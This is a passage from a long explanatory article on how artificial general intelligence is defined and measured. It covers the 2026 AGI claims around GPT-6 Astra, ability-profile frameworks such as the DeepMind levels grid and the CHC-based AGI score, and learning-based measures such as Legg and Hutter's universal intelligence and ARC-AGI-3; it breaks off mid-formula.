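# How artificial general intelligence is defined, tested and certified

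## What is AGI, and who needs to know whether it has arrived?

Most people who use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) would agree that it means an AI system with human-level or better ability across a wide range of tasks. They disagree about how good the system must be, at which tasks, and compared with whom. They usually contrast AGI with narrow AI, a system that does only one thing, such as playing chess, perhaps better than any person. Several of the largest AI companies have made AGI their goal, and investors have put enormous sums behind it, but there is no agreed test for whether someone has built it.

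The lack of a test began to matter in practice in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that AGI had arrived.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman's statements about AGI were less definite than the headlines about them. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that at the briefing he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as adding, "I think we're there." When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that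 the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from the briefing quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials contain no formal claim of AGI either.

The fullest first-hand record is the transcript of Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place shortly before the launch. Brockman says that "we're into the AGI era now" but declines to pick a model. He says it may have been the previous one, Astra, or the next, but "somewhere in there, I think we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold". That last remark seems to set a rough standard, based on what people who are not AI specialists believe a system called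 AGI would be able to do. Brockman does not say how he knows where most people's threshold lies, and in the same interview he calls AGI "this blurry thing" for which people have their own definitions.

Huang offered less. According to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), his post traced four years of progress from ChatGPT through o1, an earlier OpenAI model, to Astra, concluded that AGI was here, and stressed Nvidia's computing power. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports more than 100,000 Nvidia chips for Astra's training, with 400,000 more to come. This was Huang's second such declaration of the year. In the first, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he cited the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Because his reason changed between the two declarations,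 it is hard to read as a criterion.

A society of AGI researchers reached the same view a week after the launch. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concluded that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and the wording bears this out. (The society traces "we're there" to the Stratechery interview. The transcript does not contain the line, which comes from the briefing.)

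Two prominent claims from November did not close this gap. On the 22nd Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the human level, had arrived. He was replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had just announced proving with its model Claude. Musk named no model and gave no specific evidence, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) noted. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that fully self-driving cars still do not exist, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours; NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) prints his reply. Neither man said why his example should decide the matter. Later that month Noam Brown of OpenAI promoted a successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra,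 as surpassing top human intelligence "in some domains"; thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reproduces the post. Brown's claim is more careful than Musk's, but pocket calculators have also surpassed top humans in some domains for decades, and the post does not list the domains it means.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a physicist, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can replace human intelligence in industrial and military work. Few people adopted the phrase. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who needed a title for a book, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, revived it in the early 2000s. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, a short history of the idea, credits the two with coining the term in 2002,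 which overlooks Gubrud's earlier use.

Goertzel wanted a term to unite the small community that had kept believing in "real thinking machines" through the 1990s. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that anyone who talked about such machines then was taken for a "nutcase". His early definition requires some self-understanding and autonomous self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built. The definition does not compare the system with people, and Goertzel still regards the human level as an arbitrary point on the way to higher intelligence.

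Other researchers did measure machines against people, as Gubrud had. According to jasmi.news, Nils Nilsson, one of the pioneers of AI, proposed an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. OpenAI's 2018 Charter takes a similar approach, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It replaces Goertzel's criterion of self-understanding with paid work, part of what jasmi.news describes as a long drift towards definitions that are measurable, practical and achievable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

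The everyday meaning of AGI has meanwhile become more demanding. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence. He would rather separate generality from level of skill. A calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, and the first large language models (systems that learn by predicting text) were already general although they were barely articulate. He and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that, by this standard, AGI had already arrived. Joscha Bach, another of the AGI pioneers, knows roughly the same facts about the machines but defines AGI differently. He says that even the far stronger systems of 2026 do not qualify, because a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet to learn.

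### Why "better than humans at most tasks" is not yet a test

Plain definitions of AGI, such as "better than humans at most tasks", leave the terms of the comparison unclear. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticized a similar phrase, OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans", by asking which humans, at what, under what conditions, and with what tools and memory.

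Whether an AI system is better than humans at most tasks can depend on the comparison group, meaning the people whose performance sets the standard. Suppose a tester draws up 100 office tasks, from reconciling accounts to answering a complaint, and gives them to an AI system, a sample of ordinary adults, and people who do each task for a living. The system beats the median adult on 82 tasks and the median professional on 46. It is therefore better than humans at most of the tasks if the comparison group is ordinary adults, but not if it is professionals.

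The choice and weighting of tasks can reverse the result again. Suppose the 82 tasks are mostly short and fill only 40 per cent of the hours people spend on such work. If the tester counts hours instead of tasks, the system fails even against ordinary adults. Information Age quotes Johnson making a related point about the Charter, that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, so the task list reflects a value judgement before any testing begins.

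A model's score can also depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model that sets its tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another that let it keep its reasoning between moves.

Reliability is what short definitions of AGI most often fail to specify. If a system succeeds on 70 per cent of its attempts at a task, and each attempt is independent, it has about a 99.8 per cent chance (1 − 0.3⁵) of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of succeeding all five times. A tester who counts the best of five attempts will therefore report near-perfect performance, while an employer who needs the task done properly every day from Monday to Friday will see at least one failure in most weeks.

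Once each of these questions has a written answer, the phrase can become an operational definition, which is a procedure whose outcome shows whether the term applies. Brockman gave the classic example in his Stratechery interview. Alan Turing found "intelligent" too vague to work with, so in a 1950 paper he proposed a test instead, which a machine passes if a person in conversation with it cannot tell it from a human. Brockman's interviewer remarked that AI had passed that point long ago, but the two went on discussing what AGI might be. When a system passes a clearly defined test, people can still doubt that the test measured the right thing.

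They doubt the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its users say it measures. This is the persistent weakness of arguments that rely on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 captures the ability to adapt to new problems but misses much else, and that because AGI is supposed to be general, probably no single test will ever be enough. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Johnson goes further and says she does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But without a stable definition, it seems nobody can justifiably say whether Astra is AGI or not.

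Even a valid test needs a pass mark, and choosing one takes judgement. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, for instance, proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. No measurement can show that the threshold should be eight rather than seven or ten, so whoever sets it has to defend the choice.

A technical threshold for AGI is a stated score or level on a stated measurement, at or above which a system counts as AGI. That same week, OpenAI had applied a threshold of this general kind to cybersecurity, designating Astra its first model to reach "critical" under its own safety framework. Fried explains that a model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. People may disagree with that criterion, but OpenAI has stated it. For AGI, Brockman offered "most people's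 threshold", which nobody had measured. This leaves open whether an evaluator should measure that threshold or write down a criterion more like the cybersecurity level and test for that.

### Claims, audits and certificates

It also matters who applies the definition, just as it matters who says a kettle is safe. If the maker prints "safe" on the box, that is a claim. If an inspector examines the kettle or the factory against a list of criteria, that is an audit, which may or may not lead to a certificate. If a body independent of the maker formally states that the kettle meets a published standard, that is certification.

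Brockman made a hedged claim. Huang made a claim about the product of a company that buys chips from his own. OpenAI's cyber designation is also a claim, but one based on a written criterion. ARC Prize's testing of Astra comes closer to an audit because an outside body applied its own published rules, though those rules were for a benchmark and not for AGI. AGI Society compared Astra's public results with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, and found that none of the tests is generally accepted. The lack of an agreed standard helps explain why no body is known to certify AGI.

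### Who acts on the answer

Nobody appears to have quantified the harm a wrong verdict would cause, but it is not hard to work out who would suffer it.

Investors have the most to lose if AGI is wrongly declared. Musser says the term has steered trillions of dollars, and 吴 treats the September announcements as tools for shaping capital markets' expectations. An investor who believes a false declaration pays for revenue from work that the system cannot do. If enough investors make this mistake, the loss spreads to the whole field. jasmi.news raises the possibility of a small "winter", a collapse in funding like those AI has been through before, if a system called AGI falls short of the name. If AGI has arrived and investors don't believe it, they miss a gain, and a company with a sound product may lose its funding.

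For workers and students, the effects of a wrong verdict are slower and harder to undo. They may abandon a profession that still needs people because they wrongly believe AGI has arrived, or spend years training for work that is gone by the time they qualify because they wrongly believe it hasn't. But they may not need a general verdict. Bauschard (2026), who thinks Astra falls short of AGI, argues in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that a system can make the assumptions underneath schooling obsolete well before it satisfies every definition of AGI. He is probably right, and the same applies to jobs. A trainee bookkeeper needs to know how AI will affect bookkeeping, and a verdict on AGI is a poor proxy for that.

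Regulators are in a similar position. They could impose heavy duties on a system they wrongly judge to be AGI, or leave a powerful one on sale without close scrutiny because they wrongly judge that it isn't. They can avoid the term by writing rules about particular dangers, but they still need a way to check systems before release, and Constantin found little provision for that in September. The American review that Astra went through is voluntary and expressly not a form of preclearance, so it doesn't officially support Brockman's claim, and the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

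The people who cannot do without the term AGI are the parties to a contract that uses it. They need a dated yes or no from someone whose answer binds both sides. A wrong answer either gives one party a release or payment it has not earned or withholds one it has. Microsoft and OpenAI once had such a clause. Brockman could call AGI a spiritual concept in September 2026 partly because, as he told the reporters, no contract depended on it any longer.

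## Can AGI be defined as a profile of human abilities?

A contract that depends on AGI needs a test that both parties can run. An obvious approach is to list human mental abilities, test the machine on each, and see where it falls short. People are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts, and psychologists have spent more than a century learning how to test them. Since 2023, researchers have developed three detailed versions of this approach. Each compares the machine with a different group of people, and researchers have not agreed how to judge a system that excels at most abilities but lacks one entirely.

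### Depth and breadth

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify AI systems in a grid with rows for performance and columns for generality. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level, according to the paper's definitions as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). The columns are narrow and general, and a general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, according to the version of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024).

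The rows run from Level 0, which means no AI, to Level 5. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the standard for each level. Level 1 is "Emerging". Level 2, "Competent", requires a system to perform at least as well as half of skilled adults (the 50th percentile). Level 3, "Expert", requires the 90th percentile, and Level 4, "Virtuoso", the 99th. Level 5, "Superhuman", requires a system to perform better than every human.

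The word "skilled" greatly raises the standard for tasks that few adults can do. Most adults cannot translate a letter from Portuguese, so a machine could beat the median adult by getting a few words right. To count as Competent, it has to match the median person who can translate Portuguese. Later users of the grid have not always kept this condition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adopts "Competent AGI" as its definition of AGI but describes it as median human-level performance on most cognitive tasks. Under that description, a machine would need almost no ability to translate Portuguese to meet the standard for the letter.

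A system's place on the grid combines a row and a column. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, is "Virtuoso Narrow AI". The general-purpose systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", so by this measure none had yet matched the median skilled adult across most tasks. That placement is out of date because far stronger models have since appeared.

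The word "most" sets a quota for combining results across tasks, so a system that forgets everything overnight could still be Competent if only a minority of the listed tasks need overnight memory. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes a different objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the grid treats every system as either narrow or general. They proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. The 2024 paper on specialized generalists added a "broad" column between narrow and general. Finer columns make the grid more informative, but it still depends on someone choosing the list of tasks.

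### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on a list of abilities instead of a list of tasks. It defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of those methods, are both co-authors, so people with very different expectations of the technology accept this definition.

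They took their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), which they consider the best-supported model of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory by giving large numbers of people many tests and checking which scores rise and fall together. For example, vocabulary is more closely linked to general knowledge than to reaction time. A statistical method called factor analysis groups the closely linked tests, and psychologists treat each group as a sign of one underlying ability.

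*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory's three layers. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as spotting a rule behind a series of examples. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and visual processing, and the top layer is a single factor of general intelligence, which psychologists call *g*. A standard list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, has 16 broad abilities. The AGI paper leaves out six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch, and makes ten domains from the rest. Each domain contributes up to 10 points to an "AGI Score", and a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

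Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (10 points each) | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to writing clear prose | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that learned routines don't solve | 0 | 7 |
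| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
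| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction (working out a rule from examples), two each for deduction and understanding what other people believe, and one each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 lost two of the induction points and the adaptation point, which required inferring an unstated sorting rule from simple feedback on its attempts.

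The tests for memory storage are much more ordinary and require a system to recall the name of a person it met yesterday, or the ending of a draft novel that the user showed it the day before. Both models scored zero on these tests. Neither earned any of the four points for avoiding invented facts, which a system can lose by describing Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the three domains closest to school subjects, accounted for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points.

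The 57 per cent score is too old to measure how far AI is from AGI in the GPT-6 era. On 19 August 2026, the definition's official page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 per cent was unlikely within a year.

Updates don't appear automatically because the definition specifies tasks, with examples, and leaves it to anyone interested to grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This protects the definition against companies that train their models on a known set of questions. It also means that two graders can reach different totals. The definition allows this because readers can decide for themselves whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. That is sensible for a scientific debate, but in a contract dispute each side would bring its own grader, and the two could disagree on the total.

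*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) assesses several families of AGI definitions and rates the human-ability profile highly because it builds on a century of test construction and names its comparison group. It also finds the definition ambiguous about whether a system must use these abilities unprompted or only when asked.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a score of 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered every tested dimension, which is a higher standard than having a degree. Many well-educated adults have forgotten their calculus or cannot keep a beat, and would presumably score below 100 per cent.

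### What a single zero costs

A system with full marks in nine of the ten domains and zero in memory storage would have an arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of 90 per cent. Its geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would be zero because one of the scores is zero. A system that scored 90 per cent in every domain would get 90 per cent on both measures. The arithmetic mean is therefore the same for a system that is slightly below standard in every domain and one that cannot store new memories.

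Hendrycks and colleagues raise a nearly identical case, warning that a system with 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They also compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, so it is odd that they add up the scores for each ability.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to adding up scores for separate abilities. An ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, which he calls compensability. He argues that human abilities depend on each other, so that poor working memory holds back reasoning, and that a good measure should drop when one essential ability is missing.

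His measure uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. When *p* is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. As *p* decreases without limit, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati computes the result for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages those results.

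On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7 per cent and GPT-5 from 58 to 24 (Fourati used a slightly earlier figure for GPT-5, one point above the current 57). He also reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5, although its zero for memory storage should make the mean zero. To avoid this, he replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. With one thousandth, the mean would be about 31 per cent, and with one billionth about 8. Nobody can measure memory to one part in a million, so the 16 per cent mostly reflects his choice of replacement value.

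Fourati supports his measure with results from an outside test, ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5 scored roughly 10 to 18 per cent on it, which is closer to the 24 per cent his measure gives than to 58 per cent. But this proves very little, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average of averages are not on the same scale. His basic objection to averaging seems right, and it doesn't depend on this comparison.

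Harsh formulas such as the geometric mean are fragile because their results depend heavily on how abilities are divided. McGrew's list has one broad ability for long-term storage and retrieval, which Hendrycks and colleagues divide into two domains. There are good reasons for the split, since GPT-5 can recall much of what it learned in training but retains nothing new. But if its scores of 0 out of 10 for storage and 4 out of 10 for retrieval were combined into one domain, that domain would score 20 per cent. The ordinary average would then rise only from 57 to 61 per cent, while the geometric mean would jump from zero to about 54.

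Splitting the domains further has the opposite effect. When Fourati applied a weighted geometric mean inside the reasoning domain, GPT-5's score fell from 70 to 19 per cent, mainly because of the one-point adaptation test.

CHC theory doesn't determine how to weight the abilities either. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws its list of abilities from CHC but gives half of the total to sensory and motor skill, so a system with full marks for cognitive ability and none for the rest would score 50 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues don't count motor skill or touch, and they describe their equal weights as one of many reasonable choices.

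If AGI means a score of 100 per cent, the choice between arithmetic and geometric means doesn't affect whether a system qualifies, because both reach 100 only when the system has full marks in every domain. The choice does matter when somebody uses the score to measure progress or sets a lower threshold, such as 90 or 95 per cent. A lower threshold is tempting because so few people would reach 100 themselves.

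Another option is to set a minimum for each ability instead of averaging the scores. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes scoring a system in each family of abilities by its worst result on any set of tests for that family. The system reaches a level only if it clears a separate threshold in every family. This seems better suited than any single average to deciding whether a system is AGI, because whoever sets the thresholds has to state openly how weak an ability such as memory can be.

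### Testing people alongside the machine

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) argues that existing tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, miss parts of human cognition and "lack robust comparisons to human performance". Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both this paper and the 2023 grid.

Their list has eight basic faculties: perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, generation (producing outputs such as speech, text or movements), metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning, holding back an impulse and switching between ways of thinking). Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones. Factual knowledge, a whole domain for Hendrycks and colleagues, is only a part of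 memory here, and reading comes under perception. A model whose score comes from school subjects would probably look weaker on this list.

The procedure has three stages:

1. Evaluators give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no model has trained on them, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks, with the same instructions and the same tools. Burnell and colleagues want the sample to represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education, which is roughly a high-school diploma.
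3. For each faculty, the evaluators work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms. The ten percentages make up its cognitive profile.

This changes the comparison group again, so the 50th percentile is now the middle of everyone who finished secondary school, rather than of skilled adults as in the 2023 grid.

Burnell and colleagues do not combine the ten results into a score or name a profile that would count as AGI. They say that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the human sample and would be likely to do well in many real-world contexts. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from that.

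The claim about half of the sample is true for each faculty separately, but not for all ten together. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. They are related, and if scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, a moderately strong link, the share is one person in eleven. About nine in ten people would therefore fail to be "above the median on everything", even though the phrase sounds like a description of an average person.

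So far the framework is a plan for measurement. The profiles in the paper describe three hypothetical systems, and the authors say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) invited outsiders to build the missing evaluations in a hackathon that Google launched on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions.

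Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a model uses a strong ability to cover for a weak one, such as by rereading a very long transcript because it cannot store memories. They think these workarounds create an illusion of generality and break down once a job needs weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, care about what a system accomplishes, not how, and would test the whole product with its built-in tools. They acknowledge that if the system can look up historical events on the internet, a test of its memory for history becomes a test of its ability to search. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison get the same tools.

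A product that saves notes after every conversation and reads them before the next one might pass a test of recalling yesterday's grocery list. Whether it has long-term memory or only a set of notes depends on which of the two approaches the evaluator follows. A fair test would probably run for weeks, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect the notes to fail over that length of time.

### Do abilities come in the same bundles in machines?

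The most serious doubt about defining AGI as a profile of human abilities concerns factor analysis. CHC theory uses it to summarize how people differ from one another, so the theory groups abilities that tend to go together in people. When a person does well on a few reading tests, an examiner can infer much about skills the tests left out, because in people those skills go together. The same inference may fail for a machine, because its skills may not go together in the same way.

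GPT-4, for example, got full marks for writing but no credit for letter-level ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues test with questions such as which letter is missing in "do_r". It would be hard to find a person with both scores. Children learn letters before they write paragraphs, but a language model takes in text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, and can learn to write without having to spell.

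A less obvious problem is that factor analysis can only detect abilities on which people differ. If all healthy adults are about equally good at something, such as remembering for an hour what task they are doing, that ability barely shows up in the data, and test designers have little reason to include it. A machine might lack that ability, and a test built for people would not show it.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat uneven abilities in machines as a finding rather than an objection to their approach. Their method tests narrow abilities separately so that strength in one cannot hide weakness in another, and it is meant to reveal gaps such as the zero score for memory storage. This answers part of the worry, but it doesn't address abilities missing from the list or cases where a machine has only some parts of a narrow ability.

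They also cite research by Ilić and Gignac, and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many AI capabilities correlate strongly with the computing power used in training. This pattern resembles *g*, but it concerns how models rank against each other and doesn't show that any one model has every ability. Two models can both score zero on memory storage while the larger one is better at everything else, as the change from GPT-4 to GPT-5 nearly illustrates.

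Burnell and colleagues also concede that some aspects of human cognition will probably not matter for machines, and that machines will probably have abilities that people lack. They call their list a starting point. They deliberately avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term stores, because that division may be specific to human brains. They defend the list by arguing that a system that lags behind people on one of the ten faculties has clearly not matched the generality of human intelligence, however its own abilities are organised.

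That defence works if AGI means matching people, because human abilities are then the right list by definition. It works less well if the profile is supposed to predict what a system will do in an office or a hospital. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance, and that nobody should deploy a system for a particular job without testing it on that job.

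*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human reference point altogether. It argues that human intelligence is a collection of specialized skills that evolution selected under particular constraints, and that there is no reason to expect the most capable machines to have the same skills. It proposes measuring how quickly and efficiently a system learns new skills, including ones that no human has. In the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, the closest measures are the ten points for memory storage and the single point for adaptation. GPT-5 scored zero on both.

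## Can AGI be defined by learning new skills or by doing paid work?

Testing a machine on a list of human abilities only works if the list is right, and nobody has studied machine minds long enough to be confident that it is. Some researchers avoid the list by defining general intelligence as the ability to learn, using whatever abilities the system has. Others judge a system only by whether it can do people's jobs.

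### Universal intelligence

The most general definition of the learning kind comes from Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared many psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They treat reasoning, planning and other abilities as means of achieving goals, and allow that a machine might achieve its goals with abilities that people lack.

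They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, the system whose intelligence is in question.
- μ is an environment, meaning anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. It could be a game of noughts and crosses or a simulated factory.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce, provided that the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
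- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces μ. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the sum, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The agent does not know in advance which environment it is in, so it can do well across many of them only by learning.

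Nobody can calculate the result exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest one that produces an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. The sum also has infinitely many terms. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", which means that a computer can keep getting closer to the answer, but nobody can tell how close it is. They instead built a prototype that tests agents on a sample of environments.

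The weights are a bigger problem for a definition of AGI. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is the best. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their focus on performance in many environments but rejects this justification. The objection seems right, at least here, because a program that simulated an accountant's office, with its clients and tax rules, would presumably take millions of bits, so a system's success or failure there would have no noticeable effect on its total.

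### Learning with little practice

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, proposed a definition closer to human life in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data. Suppose one player reaches a decent standard at chess after 20 games, and a program reaches a higher one after 20 million. The program is better at chess, but the player learned far more from each game, and for Chollet this makes the player more intelligent. Leaving out some refinements, his measure is:

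intelligence ≈ generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience), averaged over a set of tasks

Priors are what is built into the system before it starts practising, and experience is that practice. Generalization difficulty is how much the situations it can then handle differ from those it practised on. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses these ideas to define AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

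Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a test now called ARC-AGI-1. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies the rule to a new grid. To keep prior knowledge equal among test-takers, the tasks rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can be inside one another. AI systems scored below 20 per cent until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in each task. People need about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for the original.

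Both tests eventually ran into the problem Chollet had wanted to avoid. In its written reasoning on one task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the numbers in the grid by their correct ARC colours, although ARC Prize had not told it which number stood for which colour or that the task came from ARC. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites this as strong evidence that the model's training data included plenty of ARC material. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar tasks, check its own answers and train on the successful attempts, so a high score may reflect an enormous amount of practice.

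### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 short video games, 110 of them private. Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing happens between moves. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win. In a made-up example, the keys move a red square, touching a yellow block changes the square's shape, and the level ends when the square reaches a matching outline. The player has to find this out by trying things. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

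Legg and Hutter had wanted something similar. They complained that ordinary intelligence tests are "static" and measure what a person already knows, whereas a "dynamic" test would measure how the person improves with feedback. Dynamic tests of people are expensive and prone to bias because the tester has to act as a teacher. Legg and Hutter pointed out that a computer could do the teaching when the test-taker is a machine.

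To find out how well people do, ARC Prize invited 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game once, without instructions. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level.

The launch announcement from ARC Prize (2026) summed up the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." These figures do not measure the same thing, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned at the time. The human figure means that at least two people in ten finished each game, so on some games as many as eight may have failed (on many others, six or more succeeded). The AI figure is a score for efficiency, which ARC Prize calculates level by level:

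level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

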